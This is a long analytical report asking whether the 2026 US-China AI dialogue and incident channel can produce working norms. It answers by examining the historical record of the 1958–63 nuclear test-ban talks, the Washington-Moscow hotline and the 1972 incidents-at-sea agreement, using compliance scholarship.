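# Can a dialogue on AI between great powers produce working norms? The record of nuclear, naval, cyber and AI talks

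## What a dialogue channel is and what would count as a working norm

A dialogue channel is a standing arrangement, such as a hotline, a consultative body or a regular series of expert talks, through which governments discuss one subject. The AFP report *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026) describes a September 2026 agreement between the United States and China to set up two channels on advanced AI, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a separate line for incidents. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether such a channel can change what either state does or will stay symbolic.

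The United States officially calls the talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue, or SI Dialogue ("SI" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The White House gave no starting date for the incident line, and it remained unclear which incidents would trigger a message or what the message would have to contain, as the Greek outlet InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). The two governments were still developing the line in mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Great powers have held such talks about nuclear weapons, warships and computer attacks since 1958. Judging that record requires some definitions first, because people use "channel" for arrangements that oblige governments to quite different things.

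### Kinds of channel

A crisis hotline is a dedicated link, usually between heads of government or defence ministries, that both sides keep ready for emergencies. It lets a leader explain an accident or ask about a troop movement without waiting for the embassies. But *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) describes the line as "simply a conduit", and the messages can calm or inflame. During the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, Washington and Moscow exchanged twenty hotline messages while they worked towards a ceasefire. In one of them, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned of a clash between the two powers, and President Lyndon Johnson responded by moving the US Sixth Fleet closer to Syria. Neither side had used the line in the weeks of mounting tension before the war. This broke no promise, because an agreement to keep a line open does not by itself oblige a government to use it.

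A notification centre adds that obligation. A notification is an agreed message that one side sends the other about a defined event within a set time, and the centre is the office whose staff send and receive these messages. A separate office is not always needed. Miller describes a 1971 American-Soviet agreement that called for messages over the existing hotline about military activities, such as missile launches, that the other side might misunderstand. Notification is a confidence-building measure, which is a step such as advance notice or data exchange that lowers the risk of misreading without limiting weapons.

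A government can also report only the incidents it knows about, and many AI incidents would begin inside private companies. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to pass rules at home that make its big companies disclose serious incidents to it. The two sides would also have to settle how grave an incident must be before one warns the other, and the work would probably call for technical staff.

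A consultative body is a commission of officials who meet to interpret an agreement, raise complaints and settle disputes before these turn into public accusations. How much it can do depends on why states break their word. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On compliance*, argue that states very often depart from a treaty without having deliberately decided to violate it. If the cause is an ambiguous clause, for example, officials can resolve much of the problem by questioning each other. Research on the aftermath of wars offers some statistical support for this. Fortna (2003), in *Scraps of Paper?*, controlled for factors such as the decisiveness of victory and the cost of the war, and still found that joint commissions for resolving disputes were among the measures that affected how long peace lasted. However, such a commission needs a rule to interpret, and it cannot force a government that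 has decided to cheat to comply.

In expert talks, officials and scientists compare how they define, measure or test something. These talks can produce a common vocabulary and some sense of what the other side fears, but the experts seldom have authority to commit their governments. The SI Dialogue, whose stated purpose is to exchange views, is mostly this kind of talk. When the participants are academics and former officials, the talks are called Track Two. They often report back to their governments, which can disown anything they said.

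A treaty negotiation aims at a text that limits what the parties may build or do, often with verification, which lets each side check that the other is keeping its commitments. It can achieve more than other channels, but it is also the most politically difficult. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, point out that ratification requires a government to assemble a coalition at home, including people who want to constrain it. Governments that do not expect to comply have little reason to take on that difficulty.

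### Legal form and actual effect

A binding agreement is one that the parties treat as an obligation under international law. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the standard reference, covers written agreements between states whatever their title, and requires the parties to perform them in good faith. A political commitment is a public promise between governments that creates no legal obligation. Negotiators have reasons to prefer a binding agreement even when no court is likely to enforce it. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway lists several in *Nonbinding International Agreements*: a breach can damage a state's reputation and bring penalties in return, domestic courts may take up the obligation, and the choice of form sends a signal.

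The legal form of an agreement is still a poor guide to its effect. Chayes and Chayes note that the parties to the International Whaling Convention complied fully with its commission's quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Conversely, *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) finds that many of the most consequential American agreements of recent years are wholly or largely nonbinding. For example, the State Department described the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran as a set of political commitments, yet Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad and removed thousands of centrifuges. The United States then left the deal in 2018, with no treaty withdrawal procedure to follow.

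A working norm is a shared rule, legally binding or not, that changes what states do. It must also be possible to tell whether states are following it. A meeting or statement that does not change what states do is a symbolic outcome, whatever its diplomatic value.

### Four questions for every case

Sorting real arrangements into these two groups takes evidence, and four questions organise it:

1. Does the text name conduct specific enough that others could see a breach?
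2. Does anyone have a duty to do something by a set time?
3. Did conduct change beyond what each side would have done anyway?
4. Did the arrangement hold when relations broke down?

Anyone with the document can answer the first two questions. A promise to exchange views on risks fails the first, because hardly anything short of refusing to meet would contradict it. A promise to give 24 hours' notice of a missile launch passes both. On the second question, the lack of a timed duty counts far more against a channel meant to carry warnings than against a prohibition. A ban on testing a weapon sets no deadline, but a state can visibly break it on any day.

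The fourth question matters because channels are easiest to run when nobody much needs them. Miller notes that the Washington-Moscow hotline has stayed in operation since 1963 through every change in the relationship. That is a real achievement, but it does not settle whether having the hotline made leaders behave better in a crisis. That belongs to the third question, which is the hardest of the four.

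### The selection problem

By the early 1990s a group of scholars, Chayes and Chayes prominent among them, had argued that states generally keep their agreements with little threat of punishment, and that governments should therefore treat lapses as problems to manage together. In *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was high but denied that it supported the others' conclusions. States choose which treaties to write and rarely spend years negotiating terms they expect to violate continually, so high compliance may only show that they promised what they already meant to do.

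Downs and colleagues give the analogy of a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music budgets do any harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. She hears few wrong notes in either district and concludes that rehearsal is useless. But the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier music, so she would need to account for the difficulty of the pieces. Comparisons of treaties must likewise account for what Downs and colleagues call depth, the extent to which an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

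A deeper agreement creates a stronger temptation to cheat. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with two countries that each begin with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. As the cuts get deeper, the gain from secretly keeping one's own tariff up grows faster than the gain from the treaty. If the only deterrent is that the injured side suspends its own cuts, a 5 percent cut survives in their model when the suspension lasts two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 percent. These figures depend on the payoffs they assume, but whenever each side would like to cheat while the other complies, more ambitious agreements need heavier penalties.

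They then find much of the arms control since 1945 shallow. The SALT II treaty of 1979, on American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons, allowed the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads to grow by 40 percent by 1985, and total nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Perfect compliance with such terms would reveal little about the power of treaties. Their example of a more demanding agreement is the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, a binding treaty that capped the size of warships. Japan broke it systematically and often in secret. The United States failed to detect most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics hindered its response to those it knew of or suspected.

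The assessment then depends on the baseline, the estimate of what states would have done anyway. Downs and colleagues suggest two crude baselines, the situation on the day of signing or the trend in the years before it. Both can mislead. The treaties at the end of the Cold War made deep cuts against either one, but both reflected a Soviet political system that was disappearing. Downs and colleagues remark that no one would measure NATO's achievements by comparing Germany's behaviour during the war with its behaviour afterwards.

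A made-up case shows how much a baseline can change the answer. Two rival navies record 100 dangerous encounters a year. They sign an accord on safe conduct at sea, and the next year they record 40. Officials credit the accord with a drop of 60. But both governments had also, for budget reasons, cut their patrols, and the number of patrols fell by 30 percent. If encounters rise and fall in step with patrols, about 70 were to be expected with no accord at all:

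100 × (1 − 0.30) = 70, and 70 − 40 = 30.

On this estimate, the accord explains at most 30 of the drop in encounters, because a change of commanders or a general easing of tension could account for part of it. An encounter also takes two ships, so if each navy cut its patrols by 30 percent, the chance of a meeting might fall to 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 percent of its old level, and the accord would explain only 9. But the estimate could also be too low. If tension was rising that year, we would expect more than 70 encounters without the accord. And if the navies cut patrols because of the accord, the encounters avoided that way also count as its effect.

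### Evidence that agreements change behaviour

The main reply to Downs and colleagues is that agreements can still have an effect even though states select the ones they join. The test case was Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's charter, under which a country gives up restrictions on payments for trade and other current transactions. Beth Simmons estimated in 2000 that accepting the article made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, asked whether such countries comply because of the commitment or because of the conditions that led them to sign. When she corrected for selection, the estimate fell to 13 points.

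Simmons and Hopkins replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. It attracts governments that intend to comply, and it still constrains them when they face unforeseen temptations later, because they have staked their reputation on it. Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without the correction for selection. For countries one year past their last restriction, the effect was 16.4 points without the correction and 12.9 with it, so selection accounted for only a small part of the gap between the two studies. Most of the rest came from other modelling choices, especially the handling of time. When they instead compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, they got effects close to Simmons's original figure. Even the lower estimate shows that the commitment had a substantial effect.

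In security, the best-known result concerns the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu matched countries inside and outside the treaty that were otherwise similar, including in how likely they were to join. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The CSIS analysis calls this the most credible statistical estimate of the treaty's effect so far, but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question, because a government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide that from researchers.

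These studies show that commitments can matter, but their findings apply only loosely to great-power channels. Both treaties have many members, so researchers can look for closely similar states to compare, but no other states closely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union. Evidence about great-power channels has to come from the timing of changes, trends before and after a commitment, and what officials did when keeping the rule was inconvenient.

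Some sceptics would not expect such a search to find much. An August 2026 publication from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that America's rivals arm themselves according to their hostile political goals, not their agreements, and use arms control to gain advantages. Chayes and Chayes treat both the claim that states break agreements whenever it suits them and the opposite claim, that states generally comply, as working assumptions that no count of treaties could prove. Individual cases can still provide evidence. Sceptics would find it hard to explain a rival that gave up something it valued and kept to the bargain after relations soured.

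### What symbolic outcomes are worth

A channel that fails the third question may still have been worth setting up. Miller reports the view that the hotline built confidence just by existing, because agreeing to it showed each side that the other understood the need for prompt contact in an emergency. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, made a similar point about AI in remarks that VOA reported. He said dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, even if the thin results of the September summit were close to the most the relationship could bear.

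Personal contacts are another benefit, and they can affect conduct in ways that no text records. Chayes and Chayes quote the trade lawyer Robert Hudec on the early years of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, when meetings resembled a reunion of the officials who had drafted it. Those officials found it personally embarrassing to break rules they had helped write. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, similarly argue that Washington and Beijing should make a habit of talking before an emergency.

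Governments can take credit for a channel without ever using it. *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy*, a study published by the Clingendael Institute in the Netherlands, finds that since 1962 states have increasingly valued hotlines for the prestige they bring rather than for their use in crises. An official's claim that a communiqué is a first step is harder to assess at the time, because it is a forecast. It can take years to learn whether the same talks produce a rule that imposes a duty.

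## 1958–1963: technical talks, the hotline and the partial test ban

In the summer of 1958, American, British and Soviet scientists met to work out how governments could detect secret nuclear tests. In the summer of 1963, their governments signed a test ban treaty that used none of the control system the scientists had designed. The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed that summer to set up the Washington-Moscow hotline. Both agreements came within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the two countries nearly went to war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Much of the groundwork was laid before the crisis, so the crisis alone does not explain the agreements.

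### Two conferences in Geneva

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout had made nuclear testing a political problem. In 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew (Richards and Zavales, 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* [comprehensive test ban treaty]). The United States and the Soviet Union were both willing to discuss a ban, but they disagreed about what should come first. The United States wanted controls, because it feared that the Soviet Union, as a closed society, could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted a promise to stop testing, because it thought inspections without a treaty would amount to espionage.

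In April 1958, President Dwight Eisenhower called technical studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". Soviet officials took this to mean that a treaty would follow the studies, but American officials meant that the studies would establish whether a treaty was feasible. The United States then sent physicists and seismologists, with three fairly junior State Department observers, while the Soviet delegation included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin.

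The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958. The experts found explosions in the air or the sea fairly easy to detect, because they produce sound waves that travel far, and those in the air also scatter radioactive debris. Outsiders may be able to detect a deep underground explosion only by its seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The experts accepted only one method of telling the two apart. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, whereas an earthquake should make it first move down at some stations. The experts had data from only one contained underground explosion to test this method, the American Rainier test of September 1957, which had a yield of 1.7 kilotons (1,700 tons of TNT).

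The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to detect. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events down to one kiloton would take about 650 stations, which the Soviet side called unacceptable. William Penney, head of the British delegation, suggested a threshold of five kilotons, with 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. Both sides accepted a system based on his plan. A contemporary press report, Papers Past's *Geneva Report*, gives the final recommendation as 170 to 180 posts worldwide.

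Even this network would leave some events unexplained. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes the experts' report as estimating that 20 to 100 continental earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. Inspectors would have to visit the sites, but the experts did not agree on who could send them. The West wanted every suspicious event inspected, while the Soviet Union wanted a control commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

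The Surprise Attack Conference opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958, with five NATO and five Warsaw Pact countries attending. In late September, US officials had still not decided whether their delegates could discuss limits on forces or only inspection (*Memorandum From Minshull to Killian*, 1958). The American Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) prepared for "discussions not negotiations", but Eisenhower's science adviser, James Killian, warned the Secretary of State that the talks could not stay strictly technical for long (*Letter From Killian to John Foster Dulles*).

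At the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, the chief Soviet delegate, Vasily Kuznetsov, declared that reliable safeguards required a complete ban on nuclear weapons, the closure of foreign bases and cuts in conventional forces. His American counterpart, William Foster, avoided disarmament and called the meeting a conference of technical experts. He insisted on speaking of "reducing" the danger of surprise attack where the Soviet side said "preventing" it. This account comes from Soviet propaganda broadcasts translated in the CIA's *USSR Note on Surprise Attack Conference* (1958), but the American planning papers are consistent with it. The delegates never agreed on an agenda. When they adjourned on 18 December without a date for resuming, Kuznetsov accused the West of wanting control posts on Soviet soil to gather military information, as Papers Past's *Conference at Geneva* reports.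 A similar mismatch occurred in May 2024, when American technical experts met Chinese diplomats to discuss AI.

The Soviet government had political aims at both conferences, so their results do not simply show that technical talks succeed and political ones fail. Moscow wanted a test ban, and a finding that outsiders could police one helped its case, so its scientists had good reason to sign the experts' report. An agreement on surprise attack that dealt only with inspection would have exposed Soviet forces without giving Moscow any of the disarmament it wanted. The test-ban experts also had a question that calculations could partly answer, and they could publish something useful while leaving the dispute over inspections to their governments.

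### New data and a halt in testing

On 22 August, the day after the experts finished, Eisenhower proposed formal negotiations from 31 October. He added that the United States would not test for a year from that date unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained about the conditions but accepted the date. All three nuclear powers tested extensively in the intervening two months and then stopped. The negotiators spent their first three weeks arguing over an agenda. The surprise attack delegates were doing the same, but the test ban negotiators gave up and went ahead without one.

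The American tests that October, a series called Hardtack II, undermined the experts' report. On 5 January 1959, the chief American delegate, James Wadsworth, told Tsarapkin that the Geneva network would reach its 90 percent standard at about 20 kilotons, not five. The main reason was that seismologists had overestimated the magnitude of the Rainier test, because the seven best stations near it had recorded unusually strong signals. An explosion of a given yield made a weaker signal than they had thought, so it resembled a smaller earthquake, and small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year, rather than 20 to 100, might be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions.

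Albert Latter of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raised a second problem. He calculated that setting off a bomb inside a large enough underground cavity might make its signal up to 300 times weaker. A US government panel thought a tenfold reduction more realistic. To improve detection, the panel recommended about 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and unmanned stations between the posts.

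Soviet delegates at first refused to consider the Hardtack data, saying that the instruments differed from those the experts had specified. They were also angry about the cavity theory, and asked why a country that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade one. Some of their later criticism was better founded. Fewer than 30 of the stations that recorded the two main Hardtack explosions were properly calibrated, and the American average included readings from distances at which seismic waves are naturally weak. At the end of 1959, a joint working group could not agree on a common statement and attached three national ones to its report. Scientists from the three countries took less than three weeks that year to agree on how to detect tests far out in space, Time reported, though nobody could yet carry out such tests.

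In February 1960, the United States tried to go around the disagreement by proposing a ban that would cover underground tests only above magnitude 4.75. The next month the Soviet Union accepted this threshold, if both sides would also refrain from smaller tests for the time being. The American estimate of what the threshold meant came from a formula based on Nevada data, in which *m* is seismic magnitude and *Y* is yield in kilotons:

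*m* = 3.9 + (2/3) log *Y*

For a magnitude of 4.75, log *Y* is 1.275, so *Y* is about 19 kilotons. Later measurements at the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan, where the rock transmitted seismic waves better, gave the relation *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*. Magnitude 4.75 then corresponds to about 2.5 kilotons there, against about 10 in Nevada by the revised American formula. Neither government knew that the limit they had agreed on would have restricted Soviet tests far more than American ones.

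The alarm of 1959 was also mistaken. Romney had estimated that experts would be unable to tell 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China from a five-kiloton explosion. Richards and Zavales conclude that the number was about zero. The first-motion method proved unreliable, but in 1963 seismologists found a better one, based on the fact that earthquakes produce much stronger surface waves than explosions whose other waves are of similar size. By the late 1960s, monitoring had reached the standard that Washington wanted in 1963, even though nobody had built the Geneva network. The negotiators knew none of this. More accurate figures would not have settled how much risk of cheating was acceptable, which Richards and Zavales call a political question.

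The halt in testing lasted almost three years with no treaty and no inspectors. France, which had not promised to stop, tested its first bomb in Algeria in February 1960. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium at the end of August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, and immediately began its largest test series up to that point. The series included an explosion of about 58 megatons and had clearly taken some time to prepare. The American laboratories, by contrast, had not even been allowed to buy cable, in case the purchase looked like preparation for testing. The United States resumed with a small underground explosion in mid-September.

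CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by an American defence research organisation, classes the moratorium as a partial success that then failed. It was more than symbolic while it lasted, because both powers had been testing heavily until the last weeks before it and both stopped, at some cost to their weapons programmes. But it rested on separate public statements rather than an agreement with a fixed period of notice. In December 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing, though he promised to announce any resumption in advance. The moratorium did not survive a breakdown in relations, which is the subject of the fourth question set out earlier.

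### How leaving out underground tests made a treaty possible

The negotiators also disagreed about who would run the control posts. The West wanted international staff, while the Soviet Union wanted citizens of the host country with four or five foreign supervisors, according to Papers Past's *Deadlock at Geneva*. But the hardest dispute was over on-site inspections. The figures below are for inspections per year on Soviet territory and come from Richards and Zavales and from Jacobson and Stein's *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (1966).

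| Date | Western demand | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the earlier 12 to 20 | None |
| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 to 3 |

The number of inspections the West asked for fell partly because seismology improved. In 1960 American officials had proposed to inspect about 30 percent of unidentified seismic events, which they thought would mean 20 visits a year. New research then showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 than those officials had assumed. Jacobson and Stein report that the estimate of unidentified events above that level fell from 60–100 a year to 10–15. The Soviet government had always said that the number of inspections was a political matter, so it had no reason to offer more when the seismology improved.

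A test ban that exempted underground tests would need no inspections, because each country could detect explosions in the air from outside the other's territory. Eisenhower suggested such a ban in April 1959, but Khrushchev rejected it because the United States could go on testing underground. In late 1961, the Soviet Union proposed a treaty covering the atmosphere, space and the sea, with a moratorium on underground tests until the two sides agreed on controls. The West refused because the proposal contained no control system. In August 1962, the United States and Britain offered a partial ban with neither a control system nor an underground moratorium. The Soviet Union rejected that too, and by then the underground moratorium was the main obstacle to a partial ban.

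Khrushchev dropped this demand on 2 July 1963. Negotiations opened in Moscow on 15 July. After the Americans tried one last time for a comprehensive ban, the delegates took up the Western draft of August 1962. On 25 July they finished the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which was nearly identical to that draft.

The treaty does well on the first question because it names conduct that others can see. It prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and any other explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the tester's borders. Its only duty with a time limit is to give three months' notice of withdrawal, but a prohibition has little need for deadlines. The treaty also does well on the fourth question, because the superpowers kept their testing underground for decades, including during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973.

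It is harder to tell how much the treaty changed conduct. The change was enormous compared with the two years before the treaty, which included the heaviest atmospheric testing on record, but some of it might have come without a treaty. Both powers had just completed large test series, American strategy was moving away from the very large warheads that needed atmospheric tests, and underground testing was becoming a practical alternative. However, France and China did not sign, and both went on testing in the atmosphere, China until 1980. They were at an earlier stage of weapons development, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the powers that signed gave up tests a nuclear state could still want. The physicist Edward Teller urged the Senate to reject the treaty because he thought the United States needed atmospheric tests to study the effects of weapons.

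The treaty was a shallow limit on weapons, in Downs and colleagues' sense of the word. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff supported it only on condition that extensive underground testing continue, and President John F. Kennedy agreed. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, the original reason for a ban, but did little to slow the arms race.

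### The hotline of 1963

The idea of a direct line was older than the Cuban crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the economist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin each proposed it to American officials. Khrushchev and Kennedy expressed interest in 1960. The United States formally proposed a line in April 1962, and the Soviet Union put forward its own proposal that summer. But the Soviet proposal was part of a plan for general disarmament, and Moscow would not separate the two, according to *Hot Line Agreements*, a US government history that the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) republished.

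During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, transmit, decode and translate. Ships and aircraft kept moving in the meantime, so a reply could be out of date when it arrived. On 12 December 1962 the United States submitted a paper listing several ways to reduce the risk of war, including a direct communications link, and said that governments could adopt them one at a time. It also argued against defining in advance every situation in which they might use the link. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in Geneva on 20 June 1963.

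Washington and Moscow chose teleprinters, machines that print typed messages sent over a wire, rather than the red telephone of popular imagination. Simon and Simon explain that officials feared hasty remarks and mistranslation on a voice line, and thought that writing would give leaders time to consider their words. The main circuit ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a backup radio circuit through Tangier, according to a copy of the agreement posted by the Aerospace Corporation (2021). Under the *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), as published by the FAS, Washington would write in English and Moscow in Russian, and each would give the other four sets of its own printing equipment. The United States would sell the Soviet Union the coding machines, and each government would prepare the coding tapes for its outgoing messages. The tapes would go through the Soviet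 embassy in Washington and the American embassy in Moscow.

These duties were specific, and a failure to perform them would have been obvious to the other side. Each government had to keep its end of the link working continuously and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader. But the agreement set no time limit for delivery and did not require either government to send a message about anything. The hotline therefore created a working norm for maintaining a channel but not for using it, so the answer to the first two questions is only partly yes.

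An early hotline message told Moscow that Kennedy had been assassinated, according to eNCA's *For 60 years, a hotline aims to keep cool*. The two governments first used the hotline in a crisis on 5 June 1967, the first day of the Arab-Israeli war. A message from Kosygin, the Soviet premier, reached Washington at 7:59 a.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and Johnson replied within about an hour. But Kosygin's first message could have gone through the embassies a few hours later.

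The next day, the hotline's speed helped little because both governments were slow. Kosygin's message went out about ten hours after the Soviet leadership had apparently settled its contents. Johnson's reply reached Moscow too late to affect the Soviet position at the United Nations, where the two countries' ambassadors were already meeting.

The exchanges that followed are better evidence that the hotline had an effect. Soviet newspapers had accused American aircraft of joining the Israeli attack. Johnson protested over the hotline, pointing out that Kosygin knew where the American carriers were. The Soviet government then checked with its own ships in the Mediterranean, which found no sign of American involvement, and the charge disappeared from the Soviet press. American diplomats had already made the same complaint through ordinary channels with little result. On 8 June, Kosygin first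 learned through the hotline that Israeli forces had attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. He passed this on to Egypt and told Johnson that he had done so.

But on 10 June Kosygin used the same line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped its advance. Six messages followed in little more than three hours. The American replies contained no counter-threat and reported that Israel had accepted a ceasefire. Simon and Simon credit the peaceful outcome mainly to American officials' restraint. They also point out that the exchange moved faster than other sources of information. A Soviet intelligence officer had orders to find out over lunch how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the matter was settled by the time he met his American contact.

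Johnson told Kosygin two weeks later that their messages had eased the situation, and the government history republished by FAS says the link has "proved its worth". Simon and Simon find only partial support for this. The hotline clearly changed how the two leaders communicated and, on a few occasions, what a government did, but nobody can show that it prevented a clash. The two governments modernised it repeatedly and used it in later crises, including the Middle East war of 1973.

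### How much the Cuban crisis explains

By October 1962, talks had already produced the following:

- The Conference of Experts agreed on a system for detecting tests in August 1958.
- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union refrained from testing from late 1958 until August 1961.
- Twelve countries, among them the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959.
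- Moscow accepted the American magnitude threshold and a joint seismic research programme in March 1960.
- Both governments had proposed a direct line between their leaders by the summer of 1962.
- The West had written the draft that became the Limited Test Ban Treaty by August 1962.

The Antarctic Treaty was the only binding agreement among these. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent and lets observers from the main parties inspect any station at any time. The Soviet Union accepted unlimited inspection there while refusing more than a token number of inspections at home. Neither power had forces in Antarctica to hide or withdraw, so the treaty required little of them at the time, although it did close off a place where they might later have competed. The treaty and the moratorium are enough to show that McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* goes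 too far in claiming that American-Soviet nuclear talks had "zero substantive results" before the crisis.

A weaker version of the claim is easier to defend. Before October 1962, the two powers had no hotline and no lasting agreement restricting weapons programmes they were actively pursuing. Nine months after the crisis, they had both. The case is strongest for the hotline, because the crisis exposed the exact problem it was meant to solve, and Moscow afterwards agreed to treat the hotline separately from general disarmament.

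The Cuban missile crisis was one of several causes of the partial test ban. Fallout had risen sharply after the test series of 1961 and 1962, and some scientists warned that milk might become unsafe. The West had already dropped the inspection requirement from its draft of a partial ban. Richards and Zavales judge that the crisis made both governments more willing to compromise, and the two sides did move slightly closer that winter on the number of inspections. But when they broke off their private talks on 31 January 1963, three months after the crisis, they were still at least five inspections a year apart.

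## 1969–1979: American and Soviet talks that changed conduct and talks that did not

Between 1969 and 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over missiles, warships, arms exports and anti-satellite weapons. The agreement on warships changed how captains behaved and is still in force. The talks on arms exports and anti-satellite weapons produced no agreement. The two governments were the same in every case, so comparing the talks can show what else mattered, though timing complicates the comparison. The successful talks ended in 1972, during the easing of tension called détente, and the failed ones began in late 1977, when relations were getting worse. The 1973 Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War suggests that good relations were not enough, because it dates from the best months of détente and still had little effect.

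| Subject | Negotiations | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles and missile defences (SALT I) | Seven sessions, November 1969 to May 1972 | A treaty on defences and a five-year freeze on missile launchers |
| Incidents at sea | Two rounds, October 1971 and May 1972 | Agreement of 25 May 1972 |
| Prevention of nuclear war | Private exchanges of drafts from spring 1972, no formal rounds | Agreement of 22 June 1973 |
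| Arms exports | Four rounds, December 1977 to December 1978 | None |
| Anti-satellite weapons | Three rounds, June 1978 to June 1979 | None |

### Collisions and mock attacks at sea

In the 1940s and 1950s, the dangerous encounters between American and Soviet forces were mostly in the air. American aircraft gathered intelligence along the Soviet border and, for a time, over Soviet territory. *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) repeats an account that the United States lost more than 200 airmen in such incidents.

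Encounters at sea became more dangerous in the 1960s as the Soviet navy grew from a coastal force into one that operated worldwide. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) describes nearly a decade of low passes by aircraft, deliberate bumping of ships and mock attacks. A carrier has to hold a steady course into the wind while its aircraft take off and land, so a ship that cuts across its bow can stop them flying. In the Sea of Japan, Soviet warships collided with USS *Walker* while the destroyer was trying to keep them away from the carrier *Hornet*. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes by the carrier *Essex* in the Norwegian Sea, then crashed while attempting another, killing its whole crew.

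The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. That year, according to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018), a Soviet destroyer had come off worse in a "game of chicken" with the British carrier *Ark Royal*. The Soviet navy had also just held an exercise called Okean 70, with more than 200 vessels in several oceans. Redden and Saunders think the Soviet Union changed its mind mainly because both sides increasingly feared that a collision could set off a larger fight. Aircraft in the earlier incidents had flown in small numbers under ground controllers' orders, but a clash between two ships could draw in others nearby before anyone in Moscow or Washington knew of it. A Soviet interpreter said privately during the negotiations that naval leaders in Moscow worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or ship-handling skill for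 such encounters.

The two navies had also become more alike. Soviet intelligence ships off the American coast were now as exposed to harassment as American ones near the Soviet Union, so a rule of restraint would protect both sides' ships. The Soviet Union had seen no such benefit in the inspections discussed in 1958. Redden and Saunders concede that the evidence is too limited to establish exactly how much each motive mattered.

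### Two rounds of navy talks

John Warner, then under secretary of the Navy, led the American delegation to Moscow in October 1971. The two sides quickly reached a provisional understanding covering all the main American aims. White House papers from the following month, including *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks* (Sonnenfeldt, 1971), partly explain this success. Soviet negotiators wanted rules for encounters between aircraft, which Warner had no authority to discuss, but they agreed to leave the matter for later. Warner warned that Moscow would expect something in return at a second round. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, therefore ordered a study of the risks before the talks went further. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a member of his staff, wanted the American position to protect the Navy's operations and intelligence gathering.

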